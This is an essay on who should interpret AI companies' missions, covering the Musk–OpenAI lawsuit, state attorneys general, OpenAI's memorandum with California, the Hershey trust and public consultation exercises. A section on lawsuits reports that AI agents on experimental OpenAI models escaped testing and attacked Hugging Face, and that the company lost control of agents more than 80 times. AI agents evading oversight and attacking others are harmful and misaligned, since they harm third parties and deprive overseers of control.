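Both sides exaggerated what the verdict meant. The jurors answered only questions about timing, but OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that they had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", although the jurors had rejected his account of when he learned the facts, an important part of his case.

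Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports only that he planned to appeal, not that he had filed. Such appeals often take more than a year, so a ruling by the end of 2026 was unlikely.

Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and appeals judges rarely overturn a finding of fact that has such support. The use of an advisory jury, which is unusual, could complicate the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict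 technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision instead of the jury's. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to prove that OpenAI broke its promises.

### Whether time limits let charities drift

Musk complained that the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Legally, it set no such precedent, because a finding about what one donor knew does not bind anyone else. California's attorney general also has ten years, not three, to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

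But he had identified a real problem with deadlines. If an organization changes in small steps, a donor may never have both a strong case and time left to bring it. OpenAI changed in steps over six years, from creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to the restructuring of 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and investors' profits were capped, and one who sued after the later steps would be told that the first step should have been warning enough.

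Donors may also receive incomplete warnings. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in 2019 said investors should "never expect a profit". OpenAI had set the cap on their profits above $250 billion, and it moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees into the subsidiary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nothing in the evidence suggested Altman told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

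Still, Musk was about as well placed as any donor could be to know what OpenAI was doing. He had co-chaired the board, knew the founders, and had people close to him who followed OpenAI's plans. Someone who publicly describes a charity as captured by a company has good reason to consult a lawyer, but Musk waited almost four more years to sue. The jury's finding was therefore reasonable, though it would be unfair to apply it to a small donor who had read only OpenAI's public announcements.

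Savitt argued for a deadline by saying that Musk had held back his claims to use them "as a weapon" against a competitor. A rival's complaint can be true whatever its motive, and a rival may be the only private party who can afford years of litigation. But the motive affects when the rival sues and what it asks for. Musk sued the year after he founded xAI, and the orders he wanted would have removed the leaders of its main competitor. He could also have settled on terms that suited xAI better than the public.

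Late lawsuits also harm people who had no part in the original promise. By 2026 Microsoft had invested more than $100 billion, and thousands of employees had joined OpenAI as it was then structured. If a court is going to undo a charity's restructuring, it should do so before others have come to rely on it. The filing deadline that applied to Musk served that purpose, but it would also have barred a suit by a donor with no company of his own.

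Time limits for donors are therefore reasonable as long as someone else can still sue. A serving director learns of each step as it happens and usually has no competing business, while an attorney general has longer to sue. The danger is that neither will sue, because most directors approved the changes and the attorney general has other priorities. The University of Western Australia's article similarly argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' rules.

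Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI to disclose information that neither its directors nor any official had published. It made public Brockman's notes, Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal and Kolter's testimony about his committee.

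## Attorneys general and other regulators

Musk obtained those documents only because a judge let his case go ahead. A state attorney general can demand a charity's records without filing a lawsuit, and doesn't need to have given it money or sat on its board.

### Where the power comes from

English law made the Crown the protector of charities because the people who benefit from a charity are usually too many and too scattered to protect themselves. The Crown acted through its attorney general, and American states gave the same role to theirs. California has written this role into the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cites in its memorandum with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general has similar authority, based mostly on court decisions. Unlike California, Delaware does not require charities to register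 with the state.

An attorney general usually starts by asking for information. Charities in California file annual reports with the attorney general's office and must notify it before some large transactions, and the office can subpoena their records. The attorney general can then object, which doesn't stop a transaction by itself but warns everyone involved that a lawsuit may follow. Few investors want to put money into a deal that a court may undo. In court, the attorney general can ask a judge to block the deal, recover money or remove directors.

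Many disputes end in a settlement, which can give an attorney general more influence over a mission than a judgment would, because judges tend to leave reasonable choices to a charity's board. A judge would be very unlikely to create the rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but the attorneys general could ask for it in exchange for not objecting.

All these powers require a charity or charitable assets. Anthropic has neither, so no attorney general could sue its directors for neglecting the mission. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but a judge is unlikely to do so over a disputed release date. Anthropic must also obey consumer protection law and other general laws that attorneys general enforce, but a company can comply with all of them and still neglect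 its mission.

Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general have to work mainly through the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. In the release dispute, an attorney general would therefore have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties by allowing the release, which is harder than showing the release was unwise.

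### The review of OpenAI's plans

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office had investigated for a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

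Outside groups disagreed about what the two officials should protect. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit little more than a "rubber stamp" for the business and wanted it dissolved and the value of its assets put to other charitable uses. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It also focused on charitable assets, which the coalition said OpenAI was diverting to private profit. The former employees who wrote that month wanted the nonprofit to keep control. These aims can conflict. If the nonprofit had dissolved, other charities might have received many billions of dollars, but the public would have lost its only legal hold on the company.

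After OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, it still had to persuade California Attorney General Rob Bonta that the new plan was fair. In a letter to his office, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit could become "one of the best-resourced and effective nonprofits in history", with funding that would grow with the company's revenues and profits. This addressed concerns about the charity's money better than concerns about who would govern AGI.

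OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on October 10 and 13, 2025, and signed the memorandum on October 27. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. She said her aims were to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure it got a fair deal in both money and technology. The two offices obtained nearly the same terms. The clearest difference is OpenAI's promise, in the first paragraph of California's list, to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, which has no equivalent in Jennings's announcement.

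### What California can demand

Most of the memorandum concerns OpenAI's structure, but a few paragraphs cover what happens afterwards. Delaware obtained matching terms on the first four.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | What the paragraph lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The company will publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission | A standard for measuring progress |
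| 18 | Foundation directors will be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | A duty to publish anything from the meetings |
| 19 | The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes | A power to forbid the change |
| 20 | The Foundation will pay for experts to help the office review those changes | Money for experts on anything else |
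| 24 | A San Francisco court will settle disputes about the memorandum | A role for the public |

The public reports go beyond Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report only to its stockholders and only every two years. But OpenAI writes the reports itself, and they are supposed to "demonstrate its progress", which assumes it will make progress. In the release dispute, the company could describe an immediate release as progress in medicine or a delay as progress in safety.

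The meetings may be more valuable. OpenAI must give the office "timely information about its operations", so the office can ask about a problem before it leads to a transaction or a scandal. Not For Private Gain predicts that this will lead the attorneys general to use the oversight powers they already have. That depends on the office asking good questions, because OpenAI helps set the agenda.

OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice of four changes: a change of control of the company, a change to its stated mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, and moving either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. During that time, the attorney general can hire experts, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit. Afterward, the Foundation may consent to the change unless a judge has stopped it.

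Paragraph 19 covers changes to the mission's wording and to who chooses its interpreters, but not changes in how they interpret it. Suppose OpenAI's directors had always thought "benefits all of humanity" meant avoiding catastrophe first, and then decided that it meant saving the most lives on average. They would release models sooner, and paragraph 19 would not require them to tell anyone.

The San Francisco court could end up defining terms that the memorandum leaves undefined, such as "safety and security". But only the parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, can take a dispute there. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, one of the businesses the nonprofit is supposed to control, signed the memorandum for the nonprofit.

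### What "no objection" means

Bonta promised in paragraph 22 of the memorandum that he "shall not object" to the restructuring, though people often describe this as an approval. Bracy, for example, writes that he "approved" it, but stresses that he did so on conditions. The promise depends on several conditions, including that OpenAI left out no material facts and that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum settles nobody's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

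California law requires the attorney general's written consent for some transactions, such as most sales of a nonprofit hospital to a business. OpenAI's deal did not require this consent, but the company needed to know that California would not try to stop it.

The memorandum also doesn't settle what the mission means, because it refers to the certificate's wording without defining AGI, "benefits" or "all of humanity". If OpenAI releases a model before finishing the misuse tests, neither OpenAI nor California can argue that the other has already accepted its reading of the mission. But the reserved rights probably become less useful over time. Once investors have bought shares in the restructured company, a judge will be reluctant to undo the restructuring, even if the attorney general has a good case.

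The condition about material facts gave critics grounds to challenge the agreement. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit it. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked him to have the nonprofit's assets independently valued and to check whether OpenAI had kept its commitments. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that the coalition also wanted to know whether OpenAI had withheld details of its contract with Cerebras, which several of OpenAI's leaders partly own. If OpenAI was already negotiating that contract in October 2025 and kept this from Bonta's office, he could argue that his promise no longer binds him. That would more likely lead to a new negotiation than to a reversal of the restructuring.

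### The first year

The *OpenAI Report Card* graded the first year in October 2026. On control by the nonprofit, it said OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the report card suggested that the timing had more to do with publicity than with governance.

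That is a little ungenerous, because Not For Private Gain had asked for a director with Christiano's background in AI safety a year earlier. A better criticism would have been about the wording of California's memorandum, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, so the appointment didn't reduce the number of people on both boards. Delaware's version calls only for two directors outside the company's board, and OpenAI clearly satisfied that.

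The critics accused OpenAI of dismantling its safety teams since the restructuring. They listed four teams, but two, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, had closed in 2024, before the memorandum existed. The closure of the Preparedness team shortly before a serious incident in July 2026 is better evidence for their case.

OpenAI could answer that it has been open about its failures. In September 2026 it disclosed several more safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. It also asked California's governor for stronger state rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

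### The Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits

During testing in July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued a subpoena in August. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of that month. Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also opened an investigation.

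On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company recently admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court had tested these claims by early December, less than three weeks after the suit was filed.

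Bonta sued under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community, such as a factory that poisons a river. Both laws apply whether or not OpenAI is a charity, and Bonta writes that AI developers must act safely "like any business". He could bring the same kind of case against Anthropic if its agents did the same thing.

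Bonta's decision not to sue under charity law was probably sensible. To win, he has to show that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards or that its experiments endangered the public. Under charity law, he would have had to show that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, and they could have replied that they relied on what the company told them. But if he wins on these grounds, the judge will not need to decide what OpenAI's mission requires. Any penalty the Foundation has to pay will also come out of money meant to benefit humanity, and Bonta's office has a duty to protect that money.

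The lawsuit also raises doubts about the memorandum's terms on information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "thwarting" his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI might say that it was protecting security details or the privacy of other victims. Even so, Bonta's office could meet senior executives every quarter, so it might have expected to hear about 80 losses of control without a subpoena.

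In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation under consumer protection law. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI tell investors more about the risks of its structure. These agencies have authority over companies that no charity controls, but their job is to protect consumers and investors. They could punish a false statement about safety tests without judging whether the tests were enough for a company that exists to benefit humanity.

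### The sale of Hershey

An attorney general who does take a view on a charity's purpose may favor the people who can vote for him. The best-known example is the attempted sale of the Hershey chocolate company in 2002.

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine set up a trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans in Pennsylvania, and he later gave it control of his company. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes and had more than half its wealth in the company's stock. The trustees decided to look for a buyer for the company to diversify the trust's investments, as most financial advisers would have told them to do. People in the town of Hershey, where the company was a major employer, were furious. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, who was running for governor at the time, asked a court to stop the sale.

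Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust, so the court should consider the harm to the community. A judge temporarily blocked the sale that September, and an appeals court upheld the order. The trustees gave up on the sale and turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company. Fisher lost the election, but Pennsylvania changed its law so that trustees in this position must consider the effect on the community.

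The trust existed to educate needy children, and it is hard to see how keeping factory jobs in the town served them. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from share prices that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million. The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of a possible sale and fell back to $65 after the trustees abandoned it.

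Fisher's side also had a reasonable argument. Milton Hershey had built the town, the factory and the school together, and residents could say he never meant the trust to sacrifice one for another. And the school was in no danger of running short of money, since the trust had around $5 billion for little more than a thousand students. But these arguments are about what Hershey wanted, and they don't explain why the interests of the town's workers should count for more than those of needy children elsewhere.

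### Whose public?

Evelyn Brody, a scholar of nonprofit law, criticized this kind of intervention in *Whose Public?* (2004). An attorney general speaks for the public, but an official elected in one state is likely to treat that state's residents as the public, which Brody called parochialism. She also objected to paternalism, in which officials replace a board's lawful decision with one they prefer. In her view, attorneys general should correct directors who breach their duties and otherwise leave a charity to its board.

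OpenAI's agreement with California shows some of the parochialism she described. Six of the memorandum's nine introductory clauses concern what OpenAI does for California, including jobs, office space, tax revenue and "over a billion dollars" a year of economic impact. Paragraph 6 describes the nonprofit's assets in the state as benefiting "the People of California", whereas the Delaware Department of Justice identified the beneficiaries as all of humanity. Changing the company's mission requires 21 days' notice, as does moving its headquarters to Nevada.

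OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is weaker than it looks, because it is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission. The promise does have a legitimate purpose, since California might find it harder to supervise OpenAI if the company moved away. But a state that expects a lot of tax from OpenAI's employees and their stock also has a reason to want the company to grow quickly. In the release dispute, that would give California a reason to prefer an immediate release that is unrelated to benefiting humanity.

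Delaware has far fewer OpenAI jobs to protect. But it earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, so it also has a reason not to frighten them. Two states with different interests are probably better than one, since each office can notice when the other is conceding too much.

### Elected officials as interpreters

The best argument for giving attorneys general a larger role is that they answer to voters. Among the people who can enforce OpenAI's mission, only Bonta and Jennings can be voted out if the public thinks they have enforced it badly. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as do Anthropic's trustees, and judges are supposed to ignore public opinion.

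However, OpenAI is supposed to benefit all of humanity, and California and Delaware together have about 40 million people, or roughly one in 200. Few voters in those states choose an attorney general for their policy on charities. Elections can also distort an official's judgment, as they may have done with Fisher. Both offices were on the ballot on November 3, 2026, during the investigations into OpenAI. Bonta at least filed his lawsuit after the election, when it could no longer win him votes.

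Attorneys general are also short of staff. In a 2016 survey, researchers at the Urban Institute and Columbia University found roughly 350 full-time employees overseeing charities nationwide, in a country with well over a million nonprofits. Jennings had to hire outside advisers to analyze OpenAI's restructuring. The experts the Foundation must pay for would help with the next transaction, but not with deciding whether three more months of misuse tests are worthwhile.

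These officials therefore seem much better suited to policing a company's conduct than to deciding whose needs its mission puts first. They can find out whether directors profited from a contract, whether OpenAI published a report it had promised, and whether it told the truth about its tests. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and both offices have shown that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's plans. But winning an election in California doesn't qualify anyone to choose between patients who need a model now and people who might die in an attack later, and an attorney general who tried to make that choice would also have to persuade a judge.

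### The tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, also judges whether an organization has a charitable purpose, but only to decide how to tax it. A charity must be organized and operated for purposes such as education or science, and its earnings must not enrich insiders. The IRS can also consider whether a charity violates fundamental public policy. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the IRS could deny tax exemption to Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating.

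The IRS does not judge which charitable choice is best. Both directors in the release dispute want to save lives, so neither plan would threaten the Foundation's tax exemption. The agency is more useful against self-dealing, because it can tax insiders who receive excessive benefits from a charity without taking money from the charity itself. Its stronger penalty, revoking the exemption, would cost the Foundation money but would not replace any directors or correct anyone's reading of the mission.

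Another tax rule could affect who interprets the mission. OpenAI began as a public charity, a status that generally depends on broad financial support. A charity that relies on one source of money may become a private foundation, and private foundations can generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock. If the IRS reclassified the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation, the Foundation might have to give up much of its voting power over the company, including the stock that lets it choose the directors.

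## Who should have the last word

Most of the people who now interpret AI companies' missions have that power because of rules that legislators and judges wrote for other purposes, such as the tax rule that determines who appoints OpenAI's directors. There is no guarantee that these are the right people to do it.

Three tests help compare the candidates. Competence is the ability to judge the facts, such as how likely someone is to misuse a new model. Accountability means that the interpreter must answer for serious mistakes to someone who can act on them. Legitimacy means that the people affected accept the interpreter's right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. A candidate can pass one test and fail another. For example, the engineers who built a model may know its dangers best, but few people outside the company would accept their right to decide whether to release it.

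### Founders, directors, judges and officials

The argument for following the founders' original intent is about reliance:

1. Donors gave money and staff took jobs because of what the founders said the organization was for.
2. If later leaders can give the mission a new meaning, they can use that money and work for something else.
3. The founders' intent is a fact about the past, so later leaders cannot change it.
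4. Where the mission is unclear, the founders' intent should therefore decide.

Founders rarely share one intent. OpenAI's were already arguing in 2017 about whether a nonprofit could pay for AGI, and in 2026 they testified against one another. Paul Brest, who coined the word "originalism" in 1980, pointed out that the many people who wrote and ratified the US Constitution had conflicting intentions, with no obvious way to combine them. Living founders also have interests of their own. Altman runs OpenAI and Musk owns a competitor, so neither is a reliable witness to what they both meant in 2015. The argument for following founders' intent is much stronger when they made a definite written promise.

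A board that adapts the mission over time has the advantage on facts:

1. What benefits humanity depends on things that change, such as how well misuse tests work and how far behind the company's rivals are.
2. Directors can learn these things sooner and in more detail than outsiders can.
3. When the facts change, directors can revise their reading of the mission at their next meeting.
4. So the board should have the last word.

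This shows that directors could interpret the mission well, but not that they would want to. A board that can revise its interpretation at the next meeting can also revise it to allow a profitable release. Tallarita finds that proposals to make companies serve more than their stockholders often rest on "risky empirical bets about corporate actors' benevolence". Removing investors' influence would not ensure that directors interpret the mission well either, since mission guardians have a mixed record.

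Judges do better on motive:

1. Nobody should decide a question when the answer affects their own wealth.
2. Founders, executives and many directors own stock in the company, while a judge who owned any would have to step aside.
3. Judges must also hear both sides and usually explain their decisions.
4. So judges should have the last word.

However, neutrality does not make judges good at estimating risks, which is one reason they usually defer to boards. Critics of judicial power also worry that judges' mistakes can be hard to correct. In Canada, according to ruleoflaw.ca, a legislature can override a judge's mistake about the common law, but a misreading of the constitution is much harder to correct. This matters less for a company, which can amend its certificate if a court misreads it.

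The argument for elected officials starts from the people in danger:

1. People who face a danger should be able to remove whoever exposes them to it.
2. Voters can remove elected officials, but not directors or trustees.
3. So elected officials should have the last word.

Parochialism is a serious problem for state attorneys general because most of the people in danger are not their voters. A national legislature would represent more people but still only a small part of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* describes a British tradition in which Parliament alone interprets its constitutional limits, and usually respects them. But British voters live under the laws their Parliament makes, while most people affected by an OpenAI model cannot vote in the United States.

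It is also unclear whether the public would prefer officials. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, mentions a poll in which people preferred that AI developers do the regulating. The poll was not about company missions, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone would see elected officials as legitimate interpreters of them.

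| Last word | Competence | Accountability | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' intent | Poor on anything new | None once the founders have left | Some, among donors and early staff |
| Board | Good, if executives are candid | Mostly to whoever appoints it | Weak outside the company |
| Judges | Good on documents, poor on risk | Appeals | Fairly good in their own country |
| Elected officials | Depends on the experts they hire | Elections | Good among their own voters |

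Officials have a stronger claim to make rules for every company than to interpret one company's mission. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues persuasively that whether AI should help identify bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on one chief executive's moral strength. A law that required misuse tests before any release would also bind OpenAI's rivals, and would leave fewer questions to settle by interpreting a mission.

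### Fixed meaning and evolving meaning

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice in interpreting constitutions. Originalists hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption until it is properly amended. Most now look for what the words meant to the public at the time, which avoids combining the private intentions of many authors. Living constitutionalists think a constitution's meaning should develop as circumstances and values change. Solum (2019), in *Originalism versus Living Constitutionalism*, complains that the debate often turns into a dispute about definitions rather than the merits.

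Originalists argue that unelected judges have no business updating the constitution, because the people themselves adopted it. This argument does not help OpenAI's founders, because humanity never voted on their certificate of incorporation. Originalists also argue that fixed meanings make the law predictable. This argument does apply to an AI company, since donors, employees and investors all need to know what they are joining.

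Suppose a company trains a companion model that hundreds of millions of lonely people come to regard as their closest friend. Most of them say they are happier, but they spend less time with other people. Nothing in OpenAI's 2015 certificate suggests that its founders had such a product in mind.

A director who follows the founders' intent would have to guess what they would have thought of friendships with machines. A director who looks for what the mission's words meant to the public in 2015 has slightly more to go on. To benefit people meant to make them better off, as it still does, but she can't tell from that definition whether a friendship with a machine does so. A director who prefers an evolving reading can also consider how opinion has changed, and can count these friendships as a benefit if most people have come to value them.

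The evolving reading may fit the case better, but it has a danger that is less serious for constitutions. A company that sells companions to hundreds of millions of people helps change what people think of such companions. It could then cite that change as proof that it is serving its mission. A fixed meaning gives critics a standard that the company's products did not shape.

The two approaches differ more on specific promises, such as OpenAI's early promise to seek to open source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". If the company built a model that could find security flaws in most of the world's software, both approaches would let it keep the model private, because publishing it would hardly benefit the public. But a fixed reading would require the directors to make that argument again for each model, including harmless ones, while an evolving reading would let them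 decide that openness suited 2015 and stop considering it.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss the constitutions, or written principles, that developers use to train AI models. They recommend keeping basic commitments, such as human rights, relatively fixed and letting the public help revise the rest. They borrow Solum's term "construction zone" for cases that the original text does not settle, where interpreters have to fill the gap. A mission to benefit humanity lies almost entirely in that zone. The theory of interpretation therefore matters much less for an AI company than for a country with a detailed constitution, and who does the interpreting matters more.

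### Asking the public

If legitimacy depends on the people affected, a fifth answer is to ask them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this.

| Exercise | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Anthropic trained a test model on the public's principles |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Ten teams, each required to involve at least 500 people | OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team |
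| Nonprofit Commission, OpenAI, 2025 | More than 500 people and 100 organizations | OpenAI started a $50 million grant fund |
| Collective alignment survey, OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI agreed to some edits to its rules for models |

All four of these exercises were consultations, and none had binding authority. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation to distinguish exercises that only inform or consult people from those that give them real power.

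In the Anthropic experiment, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how the organizers chose among the 275 statements that remained after moderation. They sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723.

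This method protects a small group from being outvoted, but it also leaves out whatever people disagree about. A statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The directors in the release dispute need to know whether avoiding catastrophe matters more than saving lives on average, but a rule about that might well fail for the same reason.

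Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and did about as well at language and math. Abiri complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 never refers to the experiment and includes none of its lessons. In Abiri's view, publishing a document makes its authors' intentions transparent but does not give them democratic authority. The test results are a weaker basis for complaint than this argument about authority, because the difference in bias was small and came from one experiment in one country.

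OpenAI gave ten teams grants of $100,000 each. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) describes the funded experiments as not intended to bind the company, "at least for now". *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and that some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. More encouragingly, one team produced guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents all supported.

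In the 2025 survey, people ranked possible answers from a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that these rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted some of the proposed changes to the Model Spec and postponed or rejected others. The reviewers also had what OpenAI calls the "gold-standard intended interpretation" of the rules, so the company decided what its own text meant.

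The Nonprofit Commission came closest to addressing the mission itself. OpenAI convened it in April 2025. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the company needed support for its restructuring at the time. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) spent three months listening to community groups. One participant told it, "If we say, we hope they listen, then we've already lost." The commission recommended a binding charter of values, continued oversight by attorneys general, regular public reports and a way for people to see how their comments had changed decisions.

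Newsday noted that the recommendations did not bind OpenAI. OpenAI's board thanked the commission but did not commit to any of them. The company announced its grant fund the day after the report came out. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records a first round of $40.5 million for 208 community organizations, and the Foundation has committed another $50 million for 2026. This money may do a lot of good, but it gives the recipients no say over OpenAI, and OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) limits the fund to organizations in the United States. OpenAI later promised to report publicly on its mission every year, but it promised this to attorneys general who could have sued.

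*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds the same pattern in public agencies, which have become good at documenting what communities think about AI "without allowing it to constrain institutional power". A company could give the public real power by letting a randomly chosen panel settle a question of values, such as how much extra weight to give catastrophes, while experts estimated the risks. The panel would need time and good information, and one that represented all of humanity would be hard to assemble.

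Someone would also have to run the panel. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their own process and found that it still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith, but they assumed that people with good intentions held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. Whoever filled those seats would have much of the power that the panel was supposed to give the public.

### Divided authority

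An interpreter whom nobody can correct becomes the real lawgiver, as Hoadly argued, and none of the candidates is good enough for that role. A company could instead divide authority among several bodies, each of which can block a decision but not order one. Suppose each body judges correctly 80% of the time whether a model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a dangerous model gets released | Chance that a safe model gets released |
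|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 4% | 64% |
| Three | 0.8% | 51% |

Three bodies stop nearly all the dangerous releases but also about half of the safe ones. That is worthwhile if a mistaken release could kill millions and a mistaken delay costs some sales. It is less so when delay also leads to deaths, as in the release dispute.

The benefit also depends on the bodies making different mistakes. If they all rely on the same test report from the company's staff, an error in the report could mislead all three, and the chance of a dangerous release might stay close to 20%. If the OpenAI Foundation's board had a veto, giving one to the company's board as well would achieve little, because most of the same people sit on both.

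Deadlock favors whoever prefers the default outcome. If a release needs everyone's consent, deadlock keeps the model in the laboratory, which suits the cautious director and the company's rivals. If a pause in training needs everyone's consent, training continues. If dropping a commitment to pause needs everyone's consent, which it did not at Anthropic, the commitment stays in force. The people who design a system of vetoes therefore have to decide which default is safer, and that decision is itself an interpretation of the mission.

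Vetoes are least useful in an emergency. If AI agents escape during a test, somebody has to order a shutdown at once, and bodies that can only refuse permission cannot do that. A body with a veto can also demand something unrelated in return for its consent. A system of vetoes therefore works best for decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and safe to postpone. A good example is releasing the weights of a powerful model, which is hard to reverse because anyone can keep a copy.

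### Published reasons and precedent

A company could also let whoever has the last word keep it, but require them to publish reasons. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how this works in court. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions, extends them to the new case and gives reasons that later judges can use. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". The constraint is not absolute, since the US Supreme Court sometimes overrules itself, as it did on abortion in 2022.

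A board that published its reasons for delaying one model would face similar pressure to explain the release of a riskier one. A director who disagreed could publish a dissent. Beltoft and colleagues want AI constitutions to include minority views, because recorded dissents give later reviewers alternatives they can adopt and show whether the same group keeps losing. If a dissent predicts a particular harm, people can also check later who judged the facts better.

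Some experimental evidence supports limiting interpreters in this way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested a panel of AI models on 5,000 scenarios and found that they agreed more often about whether a response broke a rule when they had instructions for interpreting the rule. But interpreters can agree and still be wrong, and the study did not test interpreters with a financial stake in the answer.

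Published positions do little by themselves to constrain companies. Abiri points out that OpenAI announced personalized advertising in January 2026, after Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. This did not quite break a promise, since Altman had not ruled out advertising forever, but his earlier statement did not stop the company. Anthropic had published its reasons for being willing to pause, and it published new reasons when it changed its mind.

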